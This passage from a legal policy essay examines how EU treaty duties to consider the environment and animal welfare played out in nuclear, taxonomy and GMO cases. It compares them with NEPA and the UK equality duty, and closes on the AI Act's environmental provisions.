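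In 2018 the General Court dismissed the action, partly because it thought the Euratom Treaty, a separate treaty on nuclear energy, excluded the sector from EU environmental rules. The Court of Justice corrected this in September 2020. Extracts in *CJEU Case C-594/18 P / Judgment*, an entry in the EU fundamental rights agency's database, show that the Court relied on Article 11 TFEU, Article 37 of the Charter and the TFEU's article on energy. The duty to preserve and improve the environment therefore applies to nuclear energy. If the Commission finds that a subsidised activity breaks EU environmental law, it must refuse the aid without examining anything else.

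The Court upheld the approval even though a treaty provision required attention to the environment. *The Court of Justice confirms the Commission decision approving United Kingdom aid* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) explains that the environmental principles cannot rule out aid for nuclear power in all circumstances, because Article 194 TFEU leaves each member state, in this case Britain, free to choose its energy sources.

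The Court also limited what the Commission has to consider. State aid of this kind must help to develop an economic activity and must not harm trade too much. The Commission checks compliance with environmental law under the first condition. Under the second, it weighs the aid's benefits against its negative effects on competition and trade, but does not have to count harm to the environment. So if a reactor complies with every environmental law but leaves waste that stays dangerous for many thousands of years, the Commission can approve the aid without weighing the waste.

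ClientEarth's *The Hinkley Point C ruling* (2021) is more optimistic. The group argues that the second point does little damage because the Commission has to examine environmental harm under the first condition anyway and is free to weigh that harm as well. It recommends that governments describe a project's environmental effects whenever they ask for approval of aid. The argument works only for harm that breaks a law. A duty to consider ought to matter most for lawful harm, since a project that breaks the law should fail without any weighing.

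ClientEarth acknowledges that the duty to check whether aid breaches other EU laws was not new, and cites a 2008 judgment. Article 11 therefore played only a small part in the case. It helped extend an existing check to nuclear energy, and two other provisions before the Court supported the same result.

Austria had more success in a case about a precise rule. In 2017 the Commission approved Hungary's plan to pay for two new reactors at its Paks nuclear power station. Hungary had given the construction contract to a Russian company without inviting other bids. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice annuls the Commission's decision to approve aid* (2025), the Commission should have checked whether this complied with EU rules on public contracts, because open bidding could have changed the cost of the reactors and so the size of the subsidy. The judges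 annulled the approval on 11 September 2025. Austria had opposed both projects, but the rules that the Commission had failed to check concerned public contracts, not the environment.

### Nuclear power and gas on the green list

One day earlier, Austria had lost another case, this one concerning the Taxonomy Regulation of 2020. The regulation sets out which investments may count as environmentally sustainable, in order to steer private money towards them. An activity must contribute substantially to at least one environmental objective, such as limiting climate change, without significantly harming the others. The Parliament and the Council left the technical criteria to the Commission, which in 2022 included some nuclear and gas activities under certain conditions.

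Enerdata's *EU Court upholds nuclear and gas green label, rejects Austria's challenge* attributes the label to pressure from countries including France, Poland and Romania. Austria made 16 arguments in its lawsuit, eight on each energy source. The summary in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 7 October 2022 — Austria v Commission* (2023) shows that they relied mainly on the Taxonomy Regulation and the precautionary principle. Austria also complained that the Commission had skipped an impact assessment, a public consultation and the climate consistency assessment required by Article 6(4) of the European Climate Law. The treaty's environmental clause is not among the arguments. The Article 11 mentioned in the summary is a provision of the Taxonomy Regulation about adapting to climate change.

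Austria's lawyers probably left out Article 11 because the Commission could reply that it had integrated environmental protection by counting nuclear power's low emissions. The climate benefit and the risk of radioactive contamination both concern the environment, and Article 11 does not explain how to compare them. The Taxonomy Regulation does, because it forbids significant harm to one environmental objective even where an activity helps another.

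The General Court nevertheless dismissed the action. *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), from the press office of the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that the Commission was entitled to treat nuclear generation as having near-zero emissions and to conclude that low-carbon alternatives could not yet meet demand reliably at sufficient scale. The judges found that the Commission had taken sufficient account of accidents and waste and did not have to demand more protection than existing safety law does. It also did not have to consider uranium mining, because it had not counted such earlier stages for other energy sources.

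So a specific test does not guarantee an outcome that favors the environment, particularly when lawmakers leave the details to the Commission. The test still made the Commission set out criteria and defend them point by point. Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling in Dispute over "Green" Nuclear Power* (2025) reported in November that Austria had decided to appeal.

### Genetically modified organisms

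EU law on genetically modified organisms contains some of the EU's most demanding environmental duties. Nearly all of them are in legislation, as the table shows.

| Duty | Where it is | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the environmental risks of each organism before its release | 2001 directive on deliberate release | No assessment, no consent |
| Monitor the organism after approval | 2001 directive | The applicant must submit a plan |
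| Renew approvals after at most ten years | 2001 directive; 2003 regulation on modified food and feed | Approval lapses without renewal |
| Obtain EFSA's opinion | 2003 regulation | The Commission must explain any departure from it |
| Take precautions when the science is uncertain | 2001 directive; the treaty's environmental chapter | Guides interpretation |
| Integrate environmental protection | Article 11 TFEU | Prescribes no particular step |

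The clause could still have led lawmakers to write the other duties. The EU's first directive on releasing genetically modified organisms dates from 1990, three years after the environmental clause entered the treaty, and already required a risk assessment. But Denmark had passed its own law on gene technology in 1986, and the Community had a commercial reason to prevent countries from writing different rules. The stricter 2001 directive followed a political crisis in which five governments, including France and Italy, declared in June 1999 that they would block new approvals until the Community tightened its rules.

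The treaty's general clause on the environment did little to help Upper Austria depart from EU legislation on genetically modified crops. The province wanted to ban the crops throughout its territory to protect organic farming and biodiversity. The treaty let a government adopt stricter rules than an internal market law if it had new scientific evidence and a problem specific to its territory. The Commission rejected the ban because it decided that Austria had shown neither, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2007. The environmental clause was in the treaty throughout, but governments could exclude modified crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy only after the Parliament and the Council changed the EU directive on these crops in 2015. By that autumn, seventeen member states had asked to use the new option.

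Specific duties can also help companies. In 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to act on an application from the seed company Pioneer to grow an insect-resistant maize. Pioneer could show this because the directive set out the next step the Commission had to take. The Commission then sent the proposal to the national governments. Of the 28, 19 opposed it, but under the voting rules this did not amount to a formal rejection. The precise procedure had forced the Commission to act on the application, but the Commission still held back from approving the crop.

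Gene editing shows how easily a specific duty can disappear. The technique changes a plant's own DNA, often without adding any from another species. In *Confédération paysanne* (2018), the Court of Justice ruled that plants made with these newer techniques fall under the 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms and so need a risk assessment. The court read the directive's exemption as covering only older methods with a long safety record, and it relied on the precautionary principle. Plant breeders and many scientists objected that an edited plant can be indistinguishable from one bred by ordinary means, and that the cost of approval would keep useful crops off the market.

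In December 2025 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to exempt many of these plants from the approval system, while keeping stricter rules for traits such as resistance to weedkillers. Article 11 applied to this decision just as it had applied to the 2001 directive, and it was compatible with both requiring an assessment and removing that requirement.

### Rules that somebody had to follow

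In each field, the provisions that changed what companies or officials did were ones that could be checked, such as a date for a sales ban or a required assessment. They were binding because they were definite, but they did not always favour the value at stake. REACH's data requirements led to more animal tests, and the rules for approving crops helped a seed company win in court.

The timing gives limited support to the argument that the treaty clauses produced these detailed provisions. Lawmakers promised the cosmetics ban before animals had a binding clause and completed it afterwards. The rules on genetically modified organisms came after the environmental clause, but also after a national law and amid public alarm. Cloning is the hardest case for the argument, because the EU did not ban it even though Article 13 was in force, EFSA's findings were clear and a ban on the technique itself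 would have cost farmers little.

Like the climate assessments, the cosmetics ban was precise but narrow. It did not protect the rats in the Symrise case because it covered only tests done to meet the requirements of one regulation. Article 13 covers the whole internal market and could have helped fill that gap if anyone had relied on it.

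## Do duties work better where courts enforce the procedure?

Courts in the United States, and sometimes in Britain, have enforced duties to consider much more strictly than the Court of Justice has enforced the treaty clauses. American judges have made officials study a risk they had skipped before going ahead. In the two technology cases described here, the officials then made much the same decision as before. The three laws below are ordinary statutes that attach a procedure to the duty.

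| Law | What officials must do | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), US | Study significant environmental effects before deciding | Courts | A judge can set the decision aside |
| Public sector equality duty, Britain | Have "due regard" to equality, and find out what they do not know | Courts | A judge can set the decision aside or declare a breach |
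| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, UK | Reply to reports on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to animals | An advisory committee and Parliament | No legal remedy against the policy |

### The American study and the "hard look"

NEPA took effect on 1 January 1970. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as licensing a dam, it must write an environmental impact statement. This detailed study covers the likely effects, the unavoidable harm and the alternatives. An agency that is unsure whether the effects are significant writes a shorter environmental assessment, which leads either to the full statement or to a "finding of no significant impact". Agencies can also exempt categories of routine action.

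Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the agency may still choose the most harmful option. The Supreme Court explained in 1989 that the act prohibits uninformed decisions, not unwise ones. But judges check whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences, which requires it to address each significant effect and give convincing reasons if it thinks an effect is small. People who stand to lose from the decision can usually sue, whereas EU courts turn most private challengers away. The comparison with the treaty clauses is inexact because NEPA cases mostly concern permits and approvals, while the clauses also bind lawmakers.

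### Bacteria that do not make frost

Some bacteria that live on leaves make a protein around which ice crystals form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene for this protein, hoping that the altered bacteria would crowd out the natural ones and protect crops from frost. In September 1982 they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which oversaw genetic engineering at the institutions it funded, to let them treat potatoes, tomatoes and beans at six sites. Nobody had yet carried out an approved release of engineered organisms into the environment.

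NIH had banned such releases in 1976. In its impact statement that year, it warned that engineered organisms might find a niche, multiply and keep spreading after the experiments stopped. In 1978 it let its director waive the ban. Its scientific advisers at first supported the Berkeley test by only seven votes to five, and the director postponed a decision. The scientists then cut the number of sites from six to one, the advisers voted 19–0 in favour, and the director approved the test in June 1983.

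The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by the biotechnology critic Jeremy Rifkin, sued that September with other groups. On 18 May 1984, a week before the planned start, a federal judge blocked the test.

The D.C. Circuit decided the appeal in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). The judges searched the file for anything on what would happen if the bacteria spread, and found one sentence in the minutes of the advisers' meeting. In it, the advisers acknowledged that insects or the wind might carry some bacteria away, but wrote that the numbers would be very small and that few would survive. They had taken the sentence almost word for word from the scientists' application. The file contained no analysis of what the surviving bacteria might do.

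The government argued that NIH's review was an environmental assessment in all but name. The judges found its content inadequate and said NIH could not excuse this by calling the effects unknown, because uncertainty is itself a reason to write a full environmental impact statement. They kept the ban on the Berkeley test until NIH had done a proper assessment, but lifted the lower court's ban on approving other releases. They also told NIH to consider a single statement for the whole programme, but did not require one.

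That one sentence might well have been enough to uphold the approval under Advocate General Geelhoed's lenient test for the EU's environmental clause. But the American judges asked whether it addressed the danger that NIH itself had identified eight years earlier.

Lindow's team later did dozens of safety experiments, first for NIH and then for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to Modern Farmer's *The First GMO Field Tests* (2014). Some may have predated the ruling. The EPA (1985) approved similar tests by the company Advanced Genetic Sciences that November. The company sprayed 2,400 strawberry plants in Brentwood, California, on 24 April 1987. Five days later, Lindow planted 2,000 treated and 2,000 untreated potato tubers near the Oregon border.

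In *Testing The Future*, the journalist Baskin (1987) describes watching an EPA crew run more than 60 vacuum pumps around the strawberry field to measure how far the bacteria drifted. No problems had appeared by the end of the test, and the sprayed plants survived temperatures several degrees colder than the unsprayed plants did.

The potato test thus began almost three years late, and the lawsuit explains only part of the delay. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Pending and Potential Planned Introductions of Genetically Engineered Organisms* (1988), also blames local opposition. Baskin adds that federal agencies had not decided how to regulate releases, and that the company had caused a scandal by injecting engineered bacteria into trees on its own roof. The reduction from six sites to one came from NIH's scientific review, not the lawsuit. The court added time and a demand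 for evidence on the one question NIH had skipped.

One of the three appeal judges, George MacKinnon, agreed with the result but criticized the foundation for not objecting earlier. NIH had invited comments on the test and received none. He thought an objection then would have brought an answer from NIH and perhaps avoided the case, and he warned of "unconscionable delays" that could cripple a promising science. The majority thought the issue too important to dismiss just because campaigners had missed a notice in the government gazette. MacKinnon's complaint about the foundation seems fair, but NIH already knew about the danger.

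### Alfalfa and the two-mile bee

Monsanto engineered alfalfa, a common animal feed, to survive its weedkiller Roundup. In June 2005 the US Department of Agriculture's plant health agency, APHIS, allowed farmers to grow it without restriction. APHIS had written only the shorter assessment. Of the 663 comments it received, 520 opposed approval.

Organic farmers feared that engineered alfalfa would contaminate their crops. Bees can carry alfalfa pollen at least two miles, and four states grow 85% of the country's alfalfa seed, so the engineered gene could easily reach a neighbour's seed field. A farmer could not then remove it, and might lose customers who would not buy engineered feed. APHIS did not deny that this could happen but considered the effect insignificant, reasoning that organic farmers were responsible for protecting their own fields.

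Alfalfa growers, the Sierra Club and other groups sued. In *Geertson Seed Farms v. Johanns* (2007), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that this reasoning was not a hard look, because APHIS had never asked whether farmers could protect themselves. Neither of its documents named a method for keeping out bees from neighboring farms. APHIS had also rejected the option of approving the crop only in certain regions without finding out how far the gene would travel. The judge ordered a full impact statement.

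According to APHIS's *Roundup Ready Alfalfa History*, the court then set the approval aside, stopped seed sales in March 2007 and banned planting after that month. Farmers who had already sown the crop could keep and sell it, but had to follow new rules on cleaning equipment, labelling containers and storing the harvest. An appeals court upheld the ban in 2008.

In June 2010 the Supreme Court overturned the ban in *Monsanto v. Geertson*, with one judge dissenting (Howe, *A quick summary of Monsanto decision*). The judges objected to the remedy but did not dispute that APHIS had needed a full statement. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms*, setting aside the 2005 approval was enough to protect the farmers who had sued, so a separate order against planting was unnecessary. That order had also stopped APHIS from approving the crop for limited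 use in the meantime.

The ruling therefore changed little in practice. Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Decision in Monsanto Case* (2010) noted that farmers could still plant virtually no engineered alfalfa until APHIS made a new decision. Two months later, a federal judge in California took the same approach to engineered sugar beet, cancelling the approval but refusing to issue an injunction, according to Faegre Drinker's *Center for Food Safety v. Vilsack* (2010).

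APHIS published its final statement on the alfalfa in December 2010, after a draft and four public meetings. By then Tom Vilsack, the agriculture secretary, was considering a plan with buffer zones and geographic limits, which mainstream farming groups opposed, according to The Hagstrom Report's *Vilsack*. The plan was close to the option that APHIS had dismissed in 2005. But on 27 January 2011 the department approved the crop without conditions. Farmers could buy plenty of seed for that spring because seed companies had been allowed to keep producing it, according to The Packer's *USDA Deregulates Roundup Ready Alfalfa* (2011).

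The USDA said it had found no sign that the alfalfa was a plant pest, the only ground on which its rules let it restrict an engineered crop. In 2013 the federal appeals court for the western states agreed that once the department had found the crop was not a pest, it had no power to keep regulating it, whatever the impact statement showed about bees and organic farms. NEPA could force the department to study the harm but gave it no power to prevent it. Article 13 TFEU has the same gap, as the attempt to ban food from cloned animals showed.

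The organic farmers gained almost four years without new planting next door, along with better information, but they did not get buffer zones. The department also revived two advisory committees and promised other help for farmers who wanted to grow engineered and ordinary crops side by side, according to Beginning Farmers' *USDA Announces Decision to Fully Deregulate Roundup Ready Alfalfa (GMO)*. Monsanto lost several seasons of sales before the government approved the product in the form Monsanto had first requested.

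### A more deferential Supreme Court

In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to interfere less with agencies' environmental reviews. The case concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin. A federal transport board had approved the railway after writing an impact statement thousands of pages long. Environmental groups and a Colorado county argued that the board had not properly studied the extra oil drilling at one end of the line or the extra refining at the other, and the D.C. Circuit agreed.

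The Supreme Court reversed that judgment by eight votes to none. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Court held that judges reviewing an environmental study must give the agency substantial deference, and that an agency does not have to study other projects that are separate from its own in time and place. The agency decides the study's scope, its level of detail and which alternatives to consider, as long as those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness", a phrase quoted in Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* (2025).

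*Heckler* would probably be decided the same way today. The drift of bacteria out of a test plot is an effect of the test itself, and NIH had not studied it at all. The alfalfa case is harder to predict. Pollen from an approved crop is a direct effect too, but APHIS had given reasons, which the district judge rejected as unconvincing. After *Seven County*, a judge might find them reasonable enough.

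The remedy may matter more than the standard of review. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* (2025) notes that a judge who finds a flaw need not cancel the approval while the agency fixes the study. In the alfalfa case, the cancelled approval kept farmers from planting the seed. If the approval stays in force, a company can finish planting or building before the agency finishes the study, and by then the decision is hard to reverse.

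The Trump administration has also reduced the number of projects that need a study. In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its general NEPA rules, which had covered every agency. In July that year President Trump signed an executive order on data centres, aimed mainly at those that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The order told agencies to identify existing exemptions that could cover these data centres and to create new ones. It also introduced a presumption that federal loans or grants covering less than half of a project's cost do not bring it under NEPA. The administration's AI plan of the same month made similar proposals.

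Many data centres never needed such a study, because a company building on private land with private money may need no federal approval. The exemptions matter most where the government offers land, money or permits, which is also where it has the most influence. They also show that a statutory procedure has the same weakness as the treaty clauses, because the people who must follow it can often decide when it applies. The European Commission did this under the treaty clauses when it called its omnibus proposals urgent.

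### Half a million faces in South Wales

Britain's equality duty grew out of the 1999 inquiry into the racist murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager in London, which found institutional racism in the police. Parliament responded by requiring public bodies to consider racial equality in whatever they do. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 extends the duty to sex, disability and other characteristics. It requires "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, but does not require any particular document.

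South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scanned the faces of people at public events, and software compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If the software found a match, an officer looked at the two images before anyone approached the person. Over about 50 deployments, the cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all of them belonging to people not on a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff who had been near the cameras twice, sued the force.

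Ed Bridges lost his challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in 2019. The judges saw no sign that the force should have suspected the software of bias against women or ethnic minorities. On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds (*Press Summary*, 2020). It found that the rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate, and that the force had breached the equality duty.

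In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal agreed that nobody had shown the police's facial recognition software to be biased, but thought the lower court had put "the cart before the horse" by relying on this. The equality duty exists so that a public body does not overlook information it ought to have, and a body that lacks the information must take reasonable steps to get it. South Wales Police had done one equality assessment, in April 2017, and had never tested the software for bias or asked an independent expert to do so.

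The force offered a police officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. The officer said he had seen no bias. In his review, 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men. He attributed the difference partly to two women on the watchlist with very common features. Of the people wrongly flagged, 98.5% were white.

That last figure does not show whether the software wrongly flags one group at a higher rate than another. Suppose that 9,000 white people and 1,000 black people walk past a camera, and the software wrongly flags nine from each group. A black passer-by is then nine times as likely to be wrongly flagged. To calculate these rates, the officer needed to know how many people from each group had passed the camera, but the system immediately deleted the images that would have shown this, to protect people's privacy.

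For commercial reasons, the manufacturer would not release details of the faces it had used to train the software. The judges found that understandable, but held that the force could not pass its duty on to a supplier. The force also could not rely on the officers who checked each match, because people make mistakes in identifying faces too, or on the fact that it was only running a trial, since a trial is a good time to look for bias.

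The equality duty is much stronger than the duty in the treaty clauses. Both leave the final balance to the decision-maker, but the equality duty puts the burden of finding out whether software discriminates on the public body. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, treat who bears this burden as the central question in the Bridges case. Someone in Bridges's position could not have tested the software himself.

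The court granted a mild remedy, a declaration that the force had broken the law, and both sides agreed that this was enough. South Wales Police did not appeal. Its deputy chief constable, Jeremy Vaughan, who led on facial recognition for police nationally, told Professional Security that nothing in the judgment "fundamentally undermines" the use of the technology.

### The tests, and what police did with them

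South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police had their facial recognition software tested by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which published its results in 2023. The software gives each comparison a score, and police choose the score at which it raises an alert. At a setting of 0.6, it recognised 89% of the people it should have and, with a watchlist of 10,000, wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences by race or sex at that setting, but at lower settings the software wrongly flagged black people more often.

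This is probably the clearest benefit of the Bridges judgment. Police now had a reason to avoid the lower settings, and a member of the public could check which setting they used. However, the finding of no difference at 0.6 is weak, because false alerts were so rare that the test had few to compare. In the year to September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces and recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for black people. Ten cases are too few to show much, and judging them would require knowing how many black and white people walked past, which was also missing in Cardiff.

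The duty did less for another system, which police use to search a national database of custody photographs for a suspect's face. In December 2025 the Home Office published laboratory tests of the software. At one setting, searches that should have found nobody returned a wrong match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of black subjects. The rate for black women was 9.9%.

Police leaders had learned of the bias through testing in 2024 and raised the setting to reduce it. The Guardian reported, citing police documents, that they lowered it again a month later because forces complained of losing leads. At the higher setting, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The duty allows police to put leads ahead of reducing bias if they have really weighed the harm, but no outsider could judge whether they had until the tests became public.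 The Home Office says it has bought replacement software without significant bias.

Live facial recognition has become an ordinary police tool. In January 2026 the government announced it would increase the number of camera vans from ten to fifty and make them available to every force in England and Wales. It has also consulted on a dedicated law, which would address the *Bridges* finding that officers had too much discretion.

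### A committee for animals

After Brexit, the British Parliament replaced Article 13 TFEU with the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which covers all vertebrates as well as animals such as octopuses, crabs and lobsters. The act sets up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may examine any UK government policy and report on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to the ways it might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings, but the act does not itself require ministers to have that regard. The committee can recommend how ministers should give animals that regard, but its recommendations must respect the same rites and traditions that Article 13 protects.

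The minister must lay a reply before Parliament within three months of a report from the committee. Suppose the government planned to let hauliers drive calves for longer without a rest. The committee could start work before the decision was final and point out that nobody had studied the effect on the calves. The minister could answer that lower transport costs mattered more, and would then have no further legal duty. If the minister did not reply, a court could probably order a reply, but not a different policy.

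The act therefore guarantees only a public exchange about animals that might not otherwise take place. There is little evidence so far that the reports have led ministers to change a policy, though such an effect would be hard to trace because ministers seldom credit an advisory committee when they change course. An outside committee has less reason to praise the government's work, which gives this design an advantage over the self-reporting that 33 members of the European Parliament proposed for Article 13. But the committee chooses a few policies at a time, while the members wanted an account of every relevant one.

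The committee is weaker than the equality duty because it doesn't make public bodies investigate the effects of their policies on their own initiative. The police had to test their software because a judge could declare them in breach of the equality duty. But a department that knows little about how a policy affects crabs can wait for the committee to ask.

### What the procedure costs

Critics of NEPA argue that it delays useful projects and lets opponents use a paperwork requirement to block projects they cannot defeat on the merits. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made this argument in the railway judgment. The figures support part of it. The Council on Environmental Quality found that impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average. The Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours faster permitting, examined 387 NEPA cases that reached appeals courts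 between 2013 and 2022. On average, the litigation ended 4.2 years after the environmental study, and the agencies won about 80% of the cases.

That success rate means that most of the projects in these cases waited years for a judge to confirm that the agency had done its job. It could also mean that agencies study the effects well because they expect lawsuits. Neither reading covers the ordinary NEPA review, since about 95% of reviews are brief checks that an exemption applies and less than 1% are full impact statements. The averages also include time that an agency would have spent on engineering, funding or local negotiations anyway, as the three-year delay to the frost experiment illustrates.

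A count of lawsuits misses some of the drawbacks of these procedures. In 1987 Baskin found that companies were avoiding engineered microbes or changing how they made them. One killed its bacteria before spraying them. Others altered microbes with chemicals or radiation, which was cruder and less predictable than gene splicing but largely unregulated. The EPA's permit rules and public hostility contributed to this as much as NEPA did. Still, a procedure that covers only one technique can push people towards a less supervised one.

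The equality duty has been less burdensome, partly because its remedies are often weaker. Bridges's victory did not cancel any arrests or legally delay any project. The duty has still drawn complaints about paperwork. A group that reviewed it for the government in 2013 found that some public bodies did more than the law required because they feared a legal challenge. The group thought it was too early to judge the duty's benefits.

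Whether a required study is worth doing depends on what it can still change. A bias test is worthwhile if police can raise a setting in response. The impact statement on alfalfa was less worthwhile, because the department itself said that no finding about organic farms could have led it to restrict the crop. In 2023 Congress kept the duty but tried to reduce the burden by limiting most impact statements to 150 pages and two years. APHIS had taken three years and ten months to complete the one on alfalfa.

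## What must AI law already take into account?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has several environmental provisions, but they mostly require people to record, report or review harm, not to reduce it. It contains nothing on animal welfare. Animals appear only in a voluntary code for the makers of the most powerful models, as one example in a list. Yet the treaty duties to consider both values applied when lawmakers wrote the Act.

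The EU AI Act's opening lines, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, give Articles 16 and 114 TFEU as its legal basis. Article 16 concerns personal data and supports a few rules, such as limits on police use of facial recognition. Nearly everything else rests on Article 114, which allows the EU to legislate for the internal market. Article 13 covers internal market policy, so lawmakers had to consider animal welfare as well as the environment. Both values were relevant, since large models use a great deal of electricity and farmers already use AI to feed, milk and monitor animals.

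### What the Commission considered in 2021

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for AI. Developers who followed the group's checklist had to consider whether their system posed a risk to the environment or animals. When the Commission turned the guidelines into a legislative proposal in April 2021, it kept the requirements on data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. It left out environmental and social well-being, which it considered too vague for a legal act and too difficult to apply. The Parliament had wanted environmental sustainability to be a requirement.

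The Commission's reason is only partly convincing. An inspector could hardly test a system for "well-being", but energy use can be measured, and the final Act requires some companies to record it.

The Commission also included a short section on environmental effects, without figures, in its impact assessment. It compared options ranging from a voluntary label to binding rules for every AI system, and expected the direct effects of its preferred option to be very limited. Extra testing would use some energy, while banning certain uses would save some. It expected the indirect effects to be larger, because people who trust AI use more of it, which takes energy but can also reduce waste, for example by helping farmers use less fertiliser.

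None of the options officials compared included a binding environmental requirement, so the comparison could not have led them to favour one. They examined how regulating AI would affect the environment, but not whether regulation could reduce the harm AI does to it. The assessment had headings for competitiveness, social effects, safety, fundamental rights and the environment, but none for animal welfare.

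A court would probably find that this was enough for the environment, at least under Advocate General Geelhoed's test, which covers only complete or manifest disregard. The silence on animals is closer to the imaginary calf regulation that nobody had checked. But the two-month period for a direct challenge ended in autumn 2024, and annulling the Act would not add the missing rule that a claimant would be complaining about.

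### What the Parliament asked for

In its 2022 opinion, the European Parliament's environment committee proposed adding the environment alongside health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the AI Act. Any system that could do major environmental harm would have counted as high-risk. High-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants or controlling a water supply, must meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban.

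The full Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023. Gailhofer, Führ and Gröger, in *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act*, describe a series of new environmental requirements. Makers of high-risk systems would have had to manage risks to the environment as well as to people. Developers of the largest models would have had to apply standards for reducing energy use and waste. Organisations that assessed a system's effects on fundamental rights would also have had to cover its foreseeable harm to the environment.

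The Parliament and the Council reached a deal that December and signed the Act on 13 June 2024, according to European Sources Online. The final Act does not include those three requirements. Article 11 applied to both the Parliament's version and the final one and was compatible with both, as it was with both versions of the rules on gene-edited plants.

Other EU laws already deal with part of the problem. The carbon market limits emissions from European power stations, and a 2023 directive makes larger data centres in the EU report their energy use. Defenders of the final text therefore have a good argument against repeating those rules in the AI Act, but neither law covers a model that a company trains in Texas and sells in Europe.

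### What survived

The table lists the main environmental provisions, together with the fundamental rights assessment. None is a duty to achieve a particular result.

| Provision | What it requires | Who must act | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1(1) | Environmental protection is among the Act's aims | Anyone interpreting the Act | Consider |
| Article 53 and Annex XI | Record a model's energy consumption | Makers of general-purpose models | Report, on request |
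| Article 40(2) | Request standards on saving energy and other resources | The Commission | Request; companies may ignore the standards |
| Article 95(2) | Encourage codes of conduct on environmental sustainability | The AI Office and member states | Encourage; companies may ignore the codes |
| Articles 3(49) and 73 | Report serious harm to the environment | Makers of high-risk systems | Report |
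| Article 27 | Assess effects on fundamental rights before using a system | Public bodies and some companies | Consider, then report |
| Article 112 | Review the codes and the energy standards by August 2028 | The Commission | Consider, then report |

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. A company that trains one must state in its technical documentation how much electricity the training used. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, can ask to see this documentation. Tech Policy Press' *Hope*, which calls the list of company duties "meager", points out that a company that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing power it used. The duty is the same however much electricity the company used, and the Act does not require the company to publish the figure. Makers of open-source models are exempt from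 this duty unless their models are among the most powerful.

Tech Policy Press also counts a provision that lets the Commission consider training energy when it decides whether a model poses a "systemic risk". That is generous to the Act, because energy is used there as a sign of how much computation went into the model, and so of how capable it may be. The source of the energy doesn't matter, so a model trained entirely on wind power would be treated the same way.

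The duty to report incidents has more practical effect. If a high-risk system controlling a sewage works malfunctioned and poisoned a river, its maker would normally have to tell the authorities within 15 days, and they could then investigate. But the duty works much better for sudden accidents than for gradual harm such as rising emissions. Animals benefit only indirectly. A farmer's dead cows might count as harm to property, much as the Court of Justice treated a lost dog as baggage, and dead fish might count as harm to the environment.

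The fundamental rights assessment is the Act's closest equivalent to the procedures that American and British courts enforce. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some private companies, such as lenders that score customers' credit, must describe who could be harmed, how, and what they will do about it. They must then notify the authorities of the results.

Whether the assessment covers the environment is debatable. Article 1(1) lists environmental protection among the Charter's fundamental rights, and in 2025 the Commission named the Charter's environmental article among the rights that the Act should promote. This would give a judge a reason to include the environment. However, Article 27 requires the assessment to identify the "natural persons and groups" at risk, which suggests that it concerns people. Article 27 also exempts systems used in critical infrastructure,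 including the supply of water, gas and electricity, where an error could do the most environmental damage. The sewage works might therefore have to report a poisoned river even though Article 27 had not required anyone to consider that danger beforehand.

The 2028 review could matter more than these provisions suggest, because the Commission must consider whether the energy standards need binding measures to support them, though it can still decide that they do not.

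### Non-human welfare in the Code of Practice

The Act also requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which stem from the models' most powerful capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) offers these companies a way to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

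That chapter contains the EU's only explicit reference to animals' interests in its rules on AI. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out two routes by which a company must identify systemic risks. On one route it draws up its own list and decides which items are systemic. The other route is a fixed list of four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic:

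- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
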